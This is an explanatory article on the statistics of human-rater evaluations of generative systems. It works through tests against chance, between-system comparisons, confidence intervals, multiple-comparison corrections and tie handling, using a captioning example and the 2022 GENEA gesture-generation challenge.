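# Testing Generative Systems with Human Raters: Comparison with Chance, Comparison between Systems, and Correction for Multiple Comparisons

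## Two questions a rating study can ask, and the statistics they need

Generative systems are computer programs that produce text, speech, images, music or animation. Developers often measure the quality of the output by having people judge it, and in some fields there is no good substitute. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues, 2023) calls careful user studies the gold standard for animated gestures, because no automatic measure of how people perceive gestures is widely accepted.

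An analyst can use raters' judgments to test whether a system's score differs from what raters would produce by guessing, and whether two systems' scores differ from each other. Even with the same judgments, the answer to one question can be yes and the other no. The two questions also require different numbers of tests and, for the same reliability, different numbers of judgments.

### Five systems and three designs

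Suppose a researcher wants to know whether five captioning systems, A to E, write captions that fit their pictures. A rater sees a picture and two captions by the same system, one written for that picture and one for a different picture, and picks the one that seems to belong. Researchers call this technique mismatching. If a system's captions have nothing to do with the pictures, raters can only guess, and in the long run they will be right 50% of the time, which is the chance baseline.

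Each system gets 500 judgments, each from a different rater looking at a different picture. (If each rater gave many judgments, the judgments would not be independent, and the arithmetic would need adjusting.) Raters pick the right caption 290 times for A (a score of 58.0%), 279 for B (55.8%), 276 for C (55.2%), 273 for D (54.6%) and 255 for E (51.0%).

In a test against chance, the analyst compares one system's result with 50%, for example D's 54.6%, without using the results of the other four systems. Testing all five systems this way takes five tests, or k tests for k systems.

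A between-system test compares two scores, such as D's 54.6% and E's 51.0%. Its null hypothesis is that the two true scores are equal, whatever their common value, so 50% has no special role. Every pair needs its own test. Each of k systems can be paired with k − 1 others, but k(k − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs.

A head-to-head vote requires fresh judgments. Raters see D's caption and E's caption for the same picture and vote for the better one. If they like the two systems equally, D wins half the votes in the long run, so the value to test against is again 50%. Here 50% represents equal preference rather than guessing, though a reader can easily mistake the result for a test against chance. Suppose E wins 280 of 500 votes, or 56%. The raters favored E, but this is no evidence that E's captions fit their pictures better than chance. It also does not contradict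 the matching scores, where D came out higher, because E may write pleasant captions that would suit almost any picture.

| Design | Null hypothesis | Tests, 5 systems | Tests, 10 systems | Judgments, 10 systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test against chance | one system's true score is 50% | 5 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Between-system test | two systems' true scores are equal | 10 | 45 | 5,000 |
| Head-to-head vote | each of two systems wins 50% of votes | 10 | 45 | 22,500 |

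The last column assumes 500 judgments for every score or every pair. Between-system tests use each system's score nine times, so 45 of them can be run with no more judgments than ten tests against chance, but they need more judgments to be as reliable.

### p-values, power and effect size

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim of no difference. For D, the null hypothesis is that the true score is 50%. If that is true, each judgment is equivalent to a fair coin flip, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible count. The probability of 273 or more heads in 500 fair flips is 0.022. The probability of a count equally far below half, 227 or fewer, is the same, and a two-sided test adds the two. The sum, 0.044, is the p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed data if the null hypothesis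 is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Before looking at the data, the analyst picks a significance level, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. When a null hypothesis is true, an analyst using the 0.05 level will wrongly reject it (a false positive) in at most 5% of studies. The rule does not limit how often the analyst fails to reject a null hypothesis that is false. Holm (1979) concluded in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* that a researcher can quite safely claim a discovery after rejecting a null hypothesis, but not after accepting one. E's p-value of 0.687 therefore leaves the question about E open.

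Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null hypothesis. Suppose a system's true score is 55%. With 500 judgments, a test against chance needs at least 273 correct picks to reach significance at the 0.05 level, and this system would reach it in about 59% of studies. With 1,000 judgments, it would do so in about 88%. D only just reached significance. If its true score is 54.6%, an identical second study would reach significance only about 52% of the time. *Ten simple rules for good research practice* puts the general chance of replicating a result with a p-value around 0.05 at 50%, and lower where publication bias has inflated the first estimate.

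The effect size is how large the difference is in the study's own units. For D it is 4.6 percentage points above 50%. A p-value is a poor guide to effect size because it also depends on the amount of data. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives an example of two groups with means of 10 and 12 and standard deviations of 5. The p-value is 0.65 with 3 observations per group and 0.000001 with 300, although the difference between the means is 2 in both cases.

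### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true scores that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true score if the study were repeated many times.

The textbook interval starts from the standard error, the typical distance between a sample score and the true score. For a share p from n independent judgments, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For D, this is √(0.546 × 0.454/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 50.2% to 59.0%. This is called the normal-approximation or Wald interval, and it works well enough here but badly when p is near 0 or 1. If the researcher had first run a small pilot with human-written captions, and raters had picked the right one in all 20 judgments, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval from 100%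 to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on small tests of language models, points out that an all-correct result is quite possible with little data.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true score at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability 0.025. Its upper limit is the true score at which a count at least as low would have that probability. The limits are 50.1% and 59.0% for D, and 83.2% and 100% for the pilot.

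Wilson's interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error at each candidate true score instead of at the observed score, and it retains every candidate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observation. Solving for the two ends gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval's centre is the proportion of right picks the researcher would get after adding about two right and two wrong picks to the data, which pulls it toward 50%. D's interval is 50.2% to 58.9%, and the pilot's is 83.9% to 100%.

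The bootstrap replaces formulas with resampling. A computer draws 500 judgments at random from D's 500, putting each one back before the next draw, and records the share of right picks. It repeats this about 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these shares are the ends of the interval, about 50.2% and 59.0%. In the pilot data all 20 picks were right, so every resample is all right picks and the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

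Simulations suggest that the bootstrap is poorly suited to small samples, although *C2-Faith* (2026), a paper on language models as judges of reasoning, describes it as well suited to simple proportions. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, drew many samples from populations with a known true share and counted how often each kind of interval covered it. The Wald interval and the basic bootstrap did worst. With fewer than 50 observations and a high true share, nominal 95% Wald intervals often covered the true share less than 90% of the time, and in some settings 60% or less. The exact interval's coverage never fell below 95%, and Wilson's interval was slightly narrower, with slightly lower coverage. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also found most bootstrap intervals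 too narrow in small samples, advises against them below 100 items, and recommends Wilson's interval for right-or-wrong scores. For D, with 500 judgments and a score near 50%, the choice of interval moves the limits by about a tenth of a percentage point.

An exact interval excludes 50% if and only if the matching two-sided exact test is significant at the 0.05 level. D received 273 right picks. If its true score were 50%, a count at least that high would have probability 0.022. The interval's lower limit is the true score at which this probability reaches 0.025, so it must be above 50%. Doubling the probability gives the test's p-value, which is therefore below 0.05. Kucherenko and colleagues use the interval as a shortcut to decide which gesture systems differ from chance. However, an interval is guaranteed to agree only with its own test. With 272 right picks, Wilson's interval would still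 just exclude 50% (p = 0.049 in its matching test), but the exact interval would just include it (p = 0.054).

| System | Right picks of 500 | Score | Exact 95% interval | Exact p-value against 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 290 | 58.0% | 53.5% to 62.4% | 0.0004 |
| B | 279 | 55.8% | 51.3% to 60.2% | 0.0107 |
| C | 276 | 55.2% | 50.7% to 59.6% | 0.0225 |
| D | 273 | 54.6% | 50.1% to 59.0% | 0.0441 |
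| E | 255 | 51.0% | 46.5% to 55.5% | 0.687 |

The intervals show the range of plausible true scores, which the verdicts "significant" and "not significant" leave out. D is significantly better than chance, but its true score could be anywhere from just above chance to 59%. E is not significantly better than chance, and its true score could be 50%, but it could also be 55%, about level with B, C and D. *Effect Estimates, Effect Sizes, Confidence Intervals, and P-values* warns that a significant difference may not matter in practice and that a non-significant one may hide an important effect. To show that E's score is close enough to 50% to ignore the difference, the researcher would have to fix a margin in advance and run an equivalence test.

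### Comparing two systems

B beats chance and E does not, but this is not enough evidence that B beats E. B scored 4.8 points higher than E. When two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 3.15 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 11.0 points, and the p-value is 0.13.

This is because the chance baseline is a fixed number with no sampling error, whereas E's score has about as much sampling error as B's. Comparing two systems therefore takes more judgments than comparing one system with chance. A system with a true score of 55% has a 59% chance of differing significantly from the 50% baseline after 500 judgments. If it is instead compared with a second system whose true score is 50%, also with 500 judgments, the chance of a significant difference drops to about 35%. Raising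 that chance back to about 59% takes 1,000 judgments for each system.

Comparing intervals by eye can also lead readers to miss a difference between systems. The relevant interval is the one around the difference itself. A's interval (53.5% to 62.4%) overlaps E's (46.5% to 55.5%), yet the difference between them is 7.0 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 13.2 and a p-value of 0.026. Arawjo lists checking whether error bars overlap among the common practices that do not establish whether the best-scoring system really is best.

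These comparisons are unpaired, since each system had its own raters and pictures. A paired test applies when each observation of one system is matched with an observation of the other, for instance because both captioned the same pictures. Suppose A and E had shared their 500 pictures, and raters picked the right caption for both systems on 175 pictures, for neither on 130, only for A on 115 and only for E on 80. The totals are still 290 and 255. McNemar's test, which *C2-Faith* uses to compare two judges on the same examples, sets aside the 305 pictures with matching outcomes and checks whether a 115 to 80 split is plausible for 195 coin flips. The p-value falls from 0.026 to about 0.015, and the interval for the difference shrinks to between 1.6 and 12.4 points. The paired result is more precise because some pictures are hard for any system to caption distinctively, and a paired analysis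 removes this variation in difficulty, as *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains.

Ratings on a scale have their own paired and unpaired tests. *ImagenWorld* (2026), which collected human ratings of image generators, uses a paired t-test to compare two models on the same tasks and Welch's t-test, which is unpaired, to compare separate groups of tasks, such as generation and editing. When ratings are ordered but the steps between them cannot be assumed equal, analysts often use rank-based tests, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired data and the Mann-Whitney U test for unpaired data.

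Pairing can also reduce statistical power. If a study has many systems and each rater sees only a few of them per screen, any two systems will seldom appear on the same screen, and a paired test comparing them has to discard the ratings from all other screens. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) switched from the Wilcoxon test to the Mann-Whitney test for this reason.

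### How false positives accumulate

A test at the 0.05 level has up to a 5% chance of a false positive when its null hypothesis is true. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance, the probability that none gives a false positive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the probability of at least one is about 40%. For five tests, it is about 23%.

For 45 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 90%. The 45 between-system tests among ten systems are not independent, since each system takes part in nine of them, but the average number of false positives does not depend on independence. If all ten systems were equally good, tests with a 5% false positive rate would produce an average of 2.25 false positives per study.

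To limit this, the analyst first has to define a family, the set of tests over which to control an error rate. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a different quantity, the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. If R is the number of rejections and V the number of false ones, the FWER is P(V ≥ 1) and the FDR is E(V/R), with V/R set to zero when there are no rejections.

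When every null hypothesis in the family is true, every rejection is false, so V/R is 1 if there are any rejections and 0 otherwise, and the FDR equals the FWER. When some null hypotheses are false, a single false rejection among many correct ones counts fully toward the FWER but only fractionally toward the FDR. The FDR is then equal to or lower than the FWER, and a procedure that controls only the FDR can reject more hypotheses.

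### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg on the same five p-values

The five tests against chance can conveniently be treated as one family. Without correction, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis for A, B, C and D. The three standard corrections compare the same p-values with different thresholds.

| System | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
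| A | 0.0004 | 0.01, reject | 0.05/5 = 0.01, reject | 1/5 × 0.05 = 0.01, reject |
| B | 0.0107 | 0.01, keep | 0.05/4 = 0.0125, reject | 2/5 × 0.05 = 0.02, reject |
| C | 0.0225 | 0.01, keep | 0.05/3 = 0.0167, stop | 3/5 × 0.05 = 0.03, reject |
| D | 0.0441 | 0.01, keep | keep | 4/5 × 0.05 = 0.04, keep |
| E | 0.687 | 0.01, keep | keep | 5/5 × 0.05 = 0.05, keep |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value here must be 0.05/5 = 0.01 or lower. Only A passes. The probability that at least one of several events occurs cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so five tests with a 1% false positive rate have an FWER of at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. The correction also reduces power. The system with a true score of 55% had a 59% chance of reaching significance when tested on its own, and now has about a 34%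 chance.

The Holm correction starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each rejection. A's p-value of 0.0004 is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the analyst rejects that null hypothesis. Four hypotheses remain, and B's 0.0107 is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the analyst rejects that one too. Three remain, and C's 0.0225 is above 0.05/3 ≈ 0.0167, so the procedure stops without rejecting the null hypotheses for C, D and E.

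Holm's method keeps the FWER at or below 5% even though it relaxes the thresholds. Suppose that m of the null hypotheses are true. By the Bonferroni argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all m of their p-values exceed 0.05/m. When the analyst reaches the first true null hypothesis, any earlier rejections were of false ones, so at least m hypotheses are left and the threshold is at most 0.05/m. If all m p-values exceed 0.05/m, the procedure therefore stops before rejecting a true null hypothesis. Because the thresholds start at Bonferroni's level and only rise, Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni. Holm gives an example with ten tests in which four null hypotheses are true, four effects are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects with probability 0.439 and Holm's method with probability 0.565. For a researcher who wants five confidence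 intervals that all cover their true values at once, Holm's method gives intervals no narrower than Bonferroni's.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank i among m with (i/m) × 0.05, and works down from the largest. E's 0.687 is above 0.05 and D's 0.0441 is above 0.04, but C's 0.0225 is below 0.03. The analyst therefore rejects the null hypothesis for C, and also for A and B, which have smaller p-values.

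Searching from the large end can carry a p-value past a threshold that it misses. Had C's p-value been 0.035 and D's 0.039, D would have met its threshold of 0.04 and taken C along, although 0.035 is above 0.03. (Statisticians now call this a step-up procedure and Holm's a step-down one. The 1995 paper used "step-down" for its own method.)

Benjamini and Hochberg apply the procedure to a trial that compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The p-value for mortality, 0.0095, was the fourth smallest. Three outcomes are significant at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, but mortality is not. It is significant under the FDR procedure, whose threshold at rank four is 0.0133. Their proof assumes that the tests are independent. The five captioning tests are, because each system had its own raters and pictures. Between-system tests that reuse the same scores are dependent, so the proof does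 not cover them. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid there, though they can be stricter than necessary when tests are strongly correlated. For such cases Arawjo recommends a step-down method by Romano and Wolf, at sample sizes of 30 or more.

Many studies report adjusted p-values instead of adjusted thresholds. The Bonferroni adjustment multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so B's 0.0107 becomes 0.054, which the reader can compare with the usual 0.05 threshold.

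The smallest p-value among the ten between-system tests is 0.026, for A against E in the unpaired version. Bonferroni and Holm would both require 0.005 for that test, and no p-value meets its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, so no two systems differ significantly under any of the three methods. The results also depend on which tests are grouped into a family. If the researcher put the five tests against chance and the ten between-system tests into one family of fifteen, all three methods would reject only the null hypothesis for A against chance.

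## The 2022 gesture-generation challenge, where the same votes were tested two ways

Gesture-generation systems take speech, as a recording, a transcript or both, and produce movements for a 3D character to accompany it. Comparing these systems used to be hard because each research group had its own recordings, animated character and questions for raters. The GENEA Challenges (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) remove those differences. The organizers give every team the same speech recordings and 3D motion capture of the speakers. Each team builds a system and sends back movements for new speech. The organizers then animate all the results on one character and pay people online to judge the videos.

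In 2022 the organizers used the same set of votes to test systems against chance and against each other. They published the counts, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

### Why the 2020 ratings failed

*A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) describes the first challenge, held in 2020, which included five teams' systems, two previously published systems as baselines, and natural motion captured from an actor. In one of the challenge's two studies, 125 raters watched videos with sound, each about ten seconds long, and rated how appropriate the gestures were for the speech on a slider from 0 to 100. The organizers told them to ignore how good the motion looked.

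The organizers also added a condition called M, in which they shuffled the actor's natural movements among the speech clips so that no movement stayed with its own speech. The movements in M look human because a human made them, but they have nothing to do with what the character is saying, so M should have come last.

M came second with a median rating of 56, behind natural motion at 81. The synthetic systems' medians ranged from 35 to 50.

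The raters were probably giving credit for lifelike movement, whatever the instructions said. The result could also mean that synthetic gestures fit speech even worse than random human gestures do, but a system that ignored the speech completely should fit it about as well as M does. A later reanalysis of the 2020 data supports the first explanation, with a correlation of 0.51 across clips between average human-likeness and average appropriateness. A team could have raised its appropriateness score just by making its character move better.

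The 2020 appropriateness study partly measured something other than appropriateness, and more raters would not have fixed that. The study was already precise enough to find significant differences for 29 of 36 pairs of conditions at the 0.01 level, after a Holm correction.

### Matching each system against itself

The 2020 organizers suggested that future challenges compare matched and mismatched motion for every entry, and the 2022 challenge did this. Kucherenko and colleagues chose 48 segments of test speech, 9.5 seconds long on average. For each condition, they shuffled the 48 pieces of motion so that none was paired with its own speech, and moved the end of each piece to match the length of its new audio.

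A rater then saw two videos side by side, with the same audio and with motion from the same condition. Only one of the motions belonged to that audio, and the side it appeared on was random. The rater chose the character whose motion best matched the speech in rhythm, intonation and meaning, or answered that the two were equal. The organizers scored each condition by adding half of the ties to the votes for the matched video and dividing by the total number of votes.

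As in the captioning example, a system that ignores its input scores 50% in the long run. This is true however well the character moves, because better motion helps both videos equally. A character that never moved would also score 50%, because every comparison would be a tie. Condition M would score 50% by construction.

Motion quality can still affect individual votes, since some clips from a system look better than others. Raters tended to pick clips with higher human-likeness ratings, but the correlation was only 0.26 in the full-body study and 0.32 in the upper-body study. Each piece of motion appeared both with its own speech and with someone else's, so an attractive clip helped the matched side in one pairing and the mismatched side in the other. This adds noise to the score without consistently raising or lowering it. For future studies, the organizers suggest pairing clips with similar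 human-likeness ratings, which should reduce the noise.

The task is hard because both clips show a character who is speaking and both start at the beginning of a phrase, so the wrong gestures can look quite plausible. Even natural motion scored only about 75%, which the organizers consider a good result given how poorly people did at similar tasks in earlier studies. A score of 100% is therefore not a realistic target for synthetic systems, and the usable range for detecting whether they use the speech is about 25 points, from chance (50%) to the score for natural motion.

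### One set of votes, two sets of verdicts

The challenge tested ten conditions in a full-body tier and eleven in an upper-body tier, where the character's legs stayed still. In the full-body appropriateness study, 247 people each judged 40 pairs of videos, four of which were attention checks. That left 8,867 votes, between 873 and 909 for each condition. FNA is natural motion, FBT is a baseline that uses only the transcript, and labels starting with FS are the teams' systems.

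| Condition | Matched | Tie | Mismatched | Score with ties split (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FNA | 590 | 138 | 163 | 74.0% (70.9 to 76.9) |
| FSH | 445 | 166 | 262 | 60.5% (57.1 to 63.8) |
| FSA | 393 | 216 | 269 | 57.1% (53.7 to 60.4) |
| FSI | 403 | 178 | 312 | 55.1% (51.7 to 58.4) |
| FSG | 406 | 184 | 319 | 54.8% (51.4 to 58.1) |
| FSB | 397 | 163 | 330 | 53.8% (50.4 to 57.1) |
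| FSC | 347 | 237 | 295 | 53.0% (49.5 to 56.3) |
| FSF | 388 | 130 | 359 | 51.7% (48.2 to 55.1) |
| FBT | 278 | 362 | 250 | 51.6% (48.2 to 55.0) |
| FSD | 329 | 256 | 302 | 51.5% (48.1 to 54.9) |

For the between-system tests, the organizers used Barnard's test, which compares two shares from independent samples. Under the null hypothesis the two shares are equal, but their common value is unknown, so the analyst computes the p-value for every possible common value and keeps the largest. The organizers applied a Holm correction across all 45 pairs of the ten conditions.

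They found 13 significant differences. Natural motion differed from each of the nine other conditions, and FSH differed from the four lowest-scoring conditions (FSC, FSF, FBT and FSD). The other 32 pairs of synthetic conditions did not differ significantly.

The tests against chance look much more favorable. The organizers checked whether each exact interval included 50%. Natural motion and five synthetic systems (FSH, FSA, FSI, FSG and FSB) scored above chance.

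The contrast is even greater in the upper-body study, where nine of the ten synthetic conditions came out above chance but none of the 45 pairwise comparisons among the ten was significant.

Kucherenko and colleagues present the test against chance, which checks whether each system's effect size differs from zero, as an alternative to comparing the systems with one another. They state that these tests, unlike the others in their user studies, are not corrected for multiple comparisons, but they do not explain why. Their discussion puts more weight on effect sizes. The synthetic conditions of both tiers scored between 1.5 and about 10 points above 50%, against about 25 for natural motion, and they conclude that generating appropriate gestures is far from solved. That emphasis seems right, because someone who read only the list of systems that beat chance would get too good an impression of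 the field.

They offer several possible reasons why the systems were so hard to tell apart. A vote with three possible answers carries less information than a slider (the 2023 challenge moved to a finer scale). Judging whether gestures fit speech may be harder than judging whether they look human. Their analysis also did not adjust for differences between raters or between videos. Or the systems may all be weak at matching gestures to speech, which would leave little difference to find.

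### FSB beat chance and FSC did not

FSB, which scored 53.8%, is on the list of systems that beat chance, while FSC, which scored 53.0%, is not. As with captioning systems B and E, these comparisons with chance do not show that FSB is better than FSC.

FSB is 0.8 points ahead of FSC. A 95% interval for the difference, recalculated from the published counts, runs from −3.8 to 5.5 points (p = 0.73), so FSC could easily be the better system.

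The same problem affects most of the list. Pairing each of the five synthetic conditions that beat chance with each of the four that did not gives 20 pairs. The organizers' between-system tests found a significant difference in only four of these pairs, all involving FSH.

Gelman and Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). They argue that even two very different p-values can come from estimates that hardly differ, so the problem is not only that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary.

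In a 2005 blog post, *the difference*, Gelman gave an example of two experiments whose results don't differ significantly, even though only one is statistically significant. They estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012) and the second is only one. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

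In a later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he works backward from the p-values. Most researchers would call p = 0.005 strong evidence and p = 0.2 no evidence. These p-values correspond to estimates 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. If the estimates came from two identical experiments, their difference would have a standard error √2 times as large as either estimate's, because both have sampling error. The gap is therefore again only about 1.1 standard errors, so two runs of the same experiment could easily produce both p-values.

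When two equally good systems are each tested against chance, often only one gets a significant result. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to misinterpretations, gives the example of two studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power. The chance that exactly one of them is significant is 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32%. In the gesture study, the chance could be higher. If two systems both had a true score of 54%, with about 887 votes each, each would score significantly above chance about 66% of the time, so exactly one of them would do so about 45% of the time.

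Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren't significant differences* describes the same error in published research. Researchers concluded that a person's number of older brothers affects homosexuality but their number of older sisters does not, because only the effect of older brothers was significant. They needed to test the difference between the two effects, and that difference does not appear to have been significant.

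### Why overlapping intervals do not test a difference

Comparing intervals by eye usually errs in the opposite direction from comparing verdicts: it misses differences, as with captioning systems A and E.

FSH's interval runs from 57.1% to 63.8% and FSG's from 51.4% to 58.1%, so they overlap by a full point. The difference between the two scores is 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 10.3 and an uncorrected p-value of about 0.015. On its own, this would be a significant difference. (It does not survive the organizers' correction for 45 tests, but that has nothing to do with the overlap.)

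To see why, suppose both scores have the same standard error, s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s either side of its score, so the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are at least 3.92s apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × s, or about 1.41s, so the difference becomes significant when the scores are 1.96 × 1.41s, or about 2.77s, apart. In the gesture study, s was roughly 1.7 points. Two systems therefore had to be about 4.7 points apart to differ significantly in an uncorrected test, but about 6.6 points apart for their intervals to separate. Requiring separate intervals is stricter because it allows for one score being far too high and the other far too low at the same time, which rarely happens.

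*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives two shortcuts that do work. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference has p < 0.05, as long as the test uses the same assumptions as the intervals. If one interval contains the other's point estimate, the difference has p > 0.05. FSB's interval contains FSC's score, so the table alone shows that those two do not differ significantly. Neither rule applies to FSH and FSG, so the analyst has to calculate the p-value for that pair.

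Authors can also draw intervals so that overlap is informative. *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study, found that 84% intervals came closest to matching a test at the 0.05 level. This agrees with the calculation above. For two intervals to separate exactly when the difference reaches 2.77s, each must extend about 1.39s on each side, and a normal interval extending that far has about 83% coverage. But authors seldom print 84% intervals, and readers still misread 95% intervals. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this misreading as a habit to unlearn.

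None of this counts against comparing an interval with the 50% line, as the organizers did, since the chance baseline has no sampling error.

### Correcting the tests against chance

The organizers corrected 45 tests and left ten uncorrected, but this difference explains only a small part of the contrast between the two analyses. The p-values below are recalculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper. In the second column, each tie counts as half a vote for each side, as in the organizers' analysis. The last column leaves ties out.

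| Condition | p-value, ties split | Holm threshold | p-value, ties dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FNA | below 0.0001 | 0.0050 | below 0.0001 |
| FSH | below 0.0001 | 0.0056 | below 0.0001 |
| FSA | below 0.0001 | 0.0063 | below 0.0001 |
| FSI | 0.0026 | 0.0071 | 0.0008 |
| FSG | 0.0043 | 0.0083 | 0.0014 |
| FSB | 0.025 | 0.0100, stop | 0.014 |
| FSC | 0.079 | not reached | 0.044 |
| FSF | 0.34 | not reached | 0.31 |
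| FBT | 0.37 | not reached | 0.24 |
| FSD | 0.38 | not reached | 0.30 |

With ties split, a Holm correction over the ten tests removes only FSB from the significant results, leaving natural motion and four synthetic systems. Bonferroni gives the same result, since FSG's p-value of 0.0043 is just below the threshold of 0.005. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would also keep FSB, because the threshold at rank six is 0.03. In the upper-body study, Holm over the eleven tests removes only USP, whose confidence interval started at 50.0%.

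Correction had a larger effect on the between-system tests. Without it, about 19 of the 45 full-body pairs would have been significant, compared with 13 after Holm correction. But even those 19 include only ten of the 36 pairs of synthetic conditions. Most of the contrast between the two kinds of test therefore comes from the extra sampling error in a difference between two scores, and from how close together the systems were.

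### What to do with ties

FSC's p-value is 0.079 if ties are split and 0.044 if they are dropped, so its significance at the 0.05 level depends on how ties are treated, a choice that is easy to overlook. The organizers split them, which is the more conservative option.

An exact binomial interval assumes every vote counts as either 0 or 1. A split tie counts as one half, which is close to the average score, so it adds almost nothing to the variance. FSC had 237 ties in 879 votes. The organizers gave half of them to the matched side (rounding up) and calculated the interval as if raters had cast 879 decisive votes, which overstates the variance by more than a third. Counting each tie as one half gives a normal-approximation interval of 50.1% to 55.8% for FSC, which excludes 50%, while the published interval of 49.5% to 56.3% includes it.

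The usual solution is the sign test, which sets the ties aside and checks the decided votes against fair coin flips, much as McNemar's test did for the captions. FSC's matched motion won 347 decided votes and lost 295. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020), a paper on comparing matched patients, gives the large-sample version:

Z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

For FSC, this gives 52/√642 = 2.05, or p = 0.040, close to the exact value of 0.044. Splitting the ties leaves the numerator unchanged but counts all 879 votes in the denominator, which gives 52/√879 = 1.75, or p = 0.079. The ties make the result less significant even though they add no evidence for or against the system.

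The test remains valid even though it discards the tied votes, a quarter of the total. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves and check the results on benchmarks, proves this. If the null hypothesis is true, each decided vote has at most a 50% chance of being a win, no matter how many votes are decided. The false positive rate of the one-sided test therefore stays at or below the chosen level for any number of ties.

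Quirk's, a trade publication for market researchers, lists several ways to treat ties: splitting them evenly, dropping them, and splitting them in proportion to the decided votes. The proportional split is risky in a significance test because it counts raters who saw no difference as though they had voted in the same proportions as everyone else. Here it would give FSC 54.0% of 879 votes and a p-value of about 0.016.

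The trinomial test keeps ties as a third outcome. The analyst estimates the probability of a tie from the data, assumes that wins and losses are equally likely, and calculates how far apart the numbers of wins and losses would be by chance. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) uses the test in a study where many participants had no preference between two kinds of model. In large samples, the trinomial test gives nearly the same answer as the sign test, because the standard deviation of wins minus losses is √(wins + losses) in both tests.

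A reported score can include ties even if the test drops them. In the upper-body study, 548 of the 989 votes for a system called USL were ties. With ties split, USL scored 56.2% and ranked third among the synthetic conditions. It won 64% of its decided votes, the highest share of any synthetic condition. The organizers suspect that raters voted for ties so often because the character barely moved. A system should not rank first if raters usually can't tell its gestures from the wrong ones, so the score with ties split is the better summary here, preferably reported with the share of ties.

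Ties are also an imperfect measure of how many raters saw no difference. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues describe it as well established that a sizable share of people state a preference between identical samples even when they can answer "no preference." This is mostly harmless in a mismatching study. Such votes should split evenly, which pulls the win rate toward 50% and makes a system harder to distinguish from chance.

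With sign tests, six synthetic systems beat chance in the full-body study instead of five, and all ten do in the upper-body study. With Holm correction as well, FSB (p = 0.014 against a threshold of 0.01) and FSC no longer beat chance in the full-body study. So the same four synthetic systems beat chance after correction however ties are treated, while the results for FSB and FSC depend on the method.

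The extra variance also affects the between-system tests. The difference between FSH and FSB has a p-value of about 0.005 when split ties are treated as full votes, and about 0.0015 when they count as halves in the variance too. The Holm threshold for a fourteenth rejection is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, so with the smaller p-value this pair might narrowly have been a fourteenth significant difference.

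Results this close to a threshold are a poor basis for strong conclusions. All these calculations treat the votes as independent, but each person cast about 36 of them, and each speech segment received about 18 votes per condition. If a few segments contained very recognizable gestures, all of these tests would understate the uncertainty.

### The price of comparing systems

How many votes would each kind of test need? For a test against chance, the approximate number for each system is

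n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 0.25 / d²

where d is the distance from 50% and 0.25 is the variance of a single yes-or-no vote near 50%. The value z₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. The value z₂ depends on the desired power and is 0.84 for 80%. To detect a true score of 55%, d is 0.05 and n is about 785. For a between-system test, both scores have sampling error, which doubles the variance, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 votes for each system.

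Bonferroni correction over 45 pairs lowers the significance level for each test to 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, and raises z₁ to 3.26. The number of votes needed rises to about 3,370 for each system.

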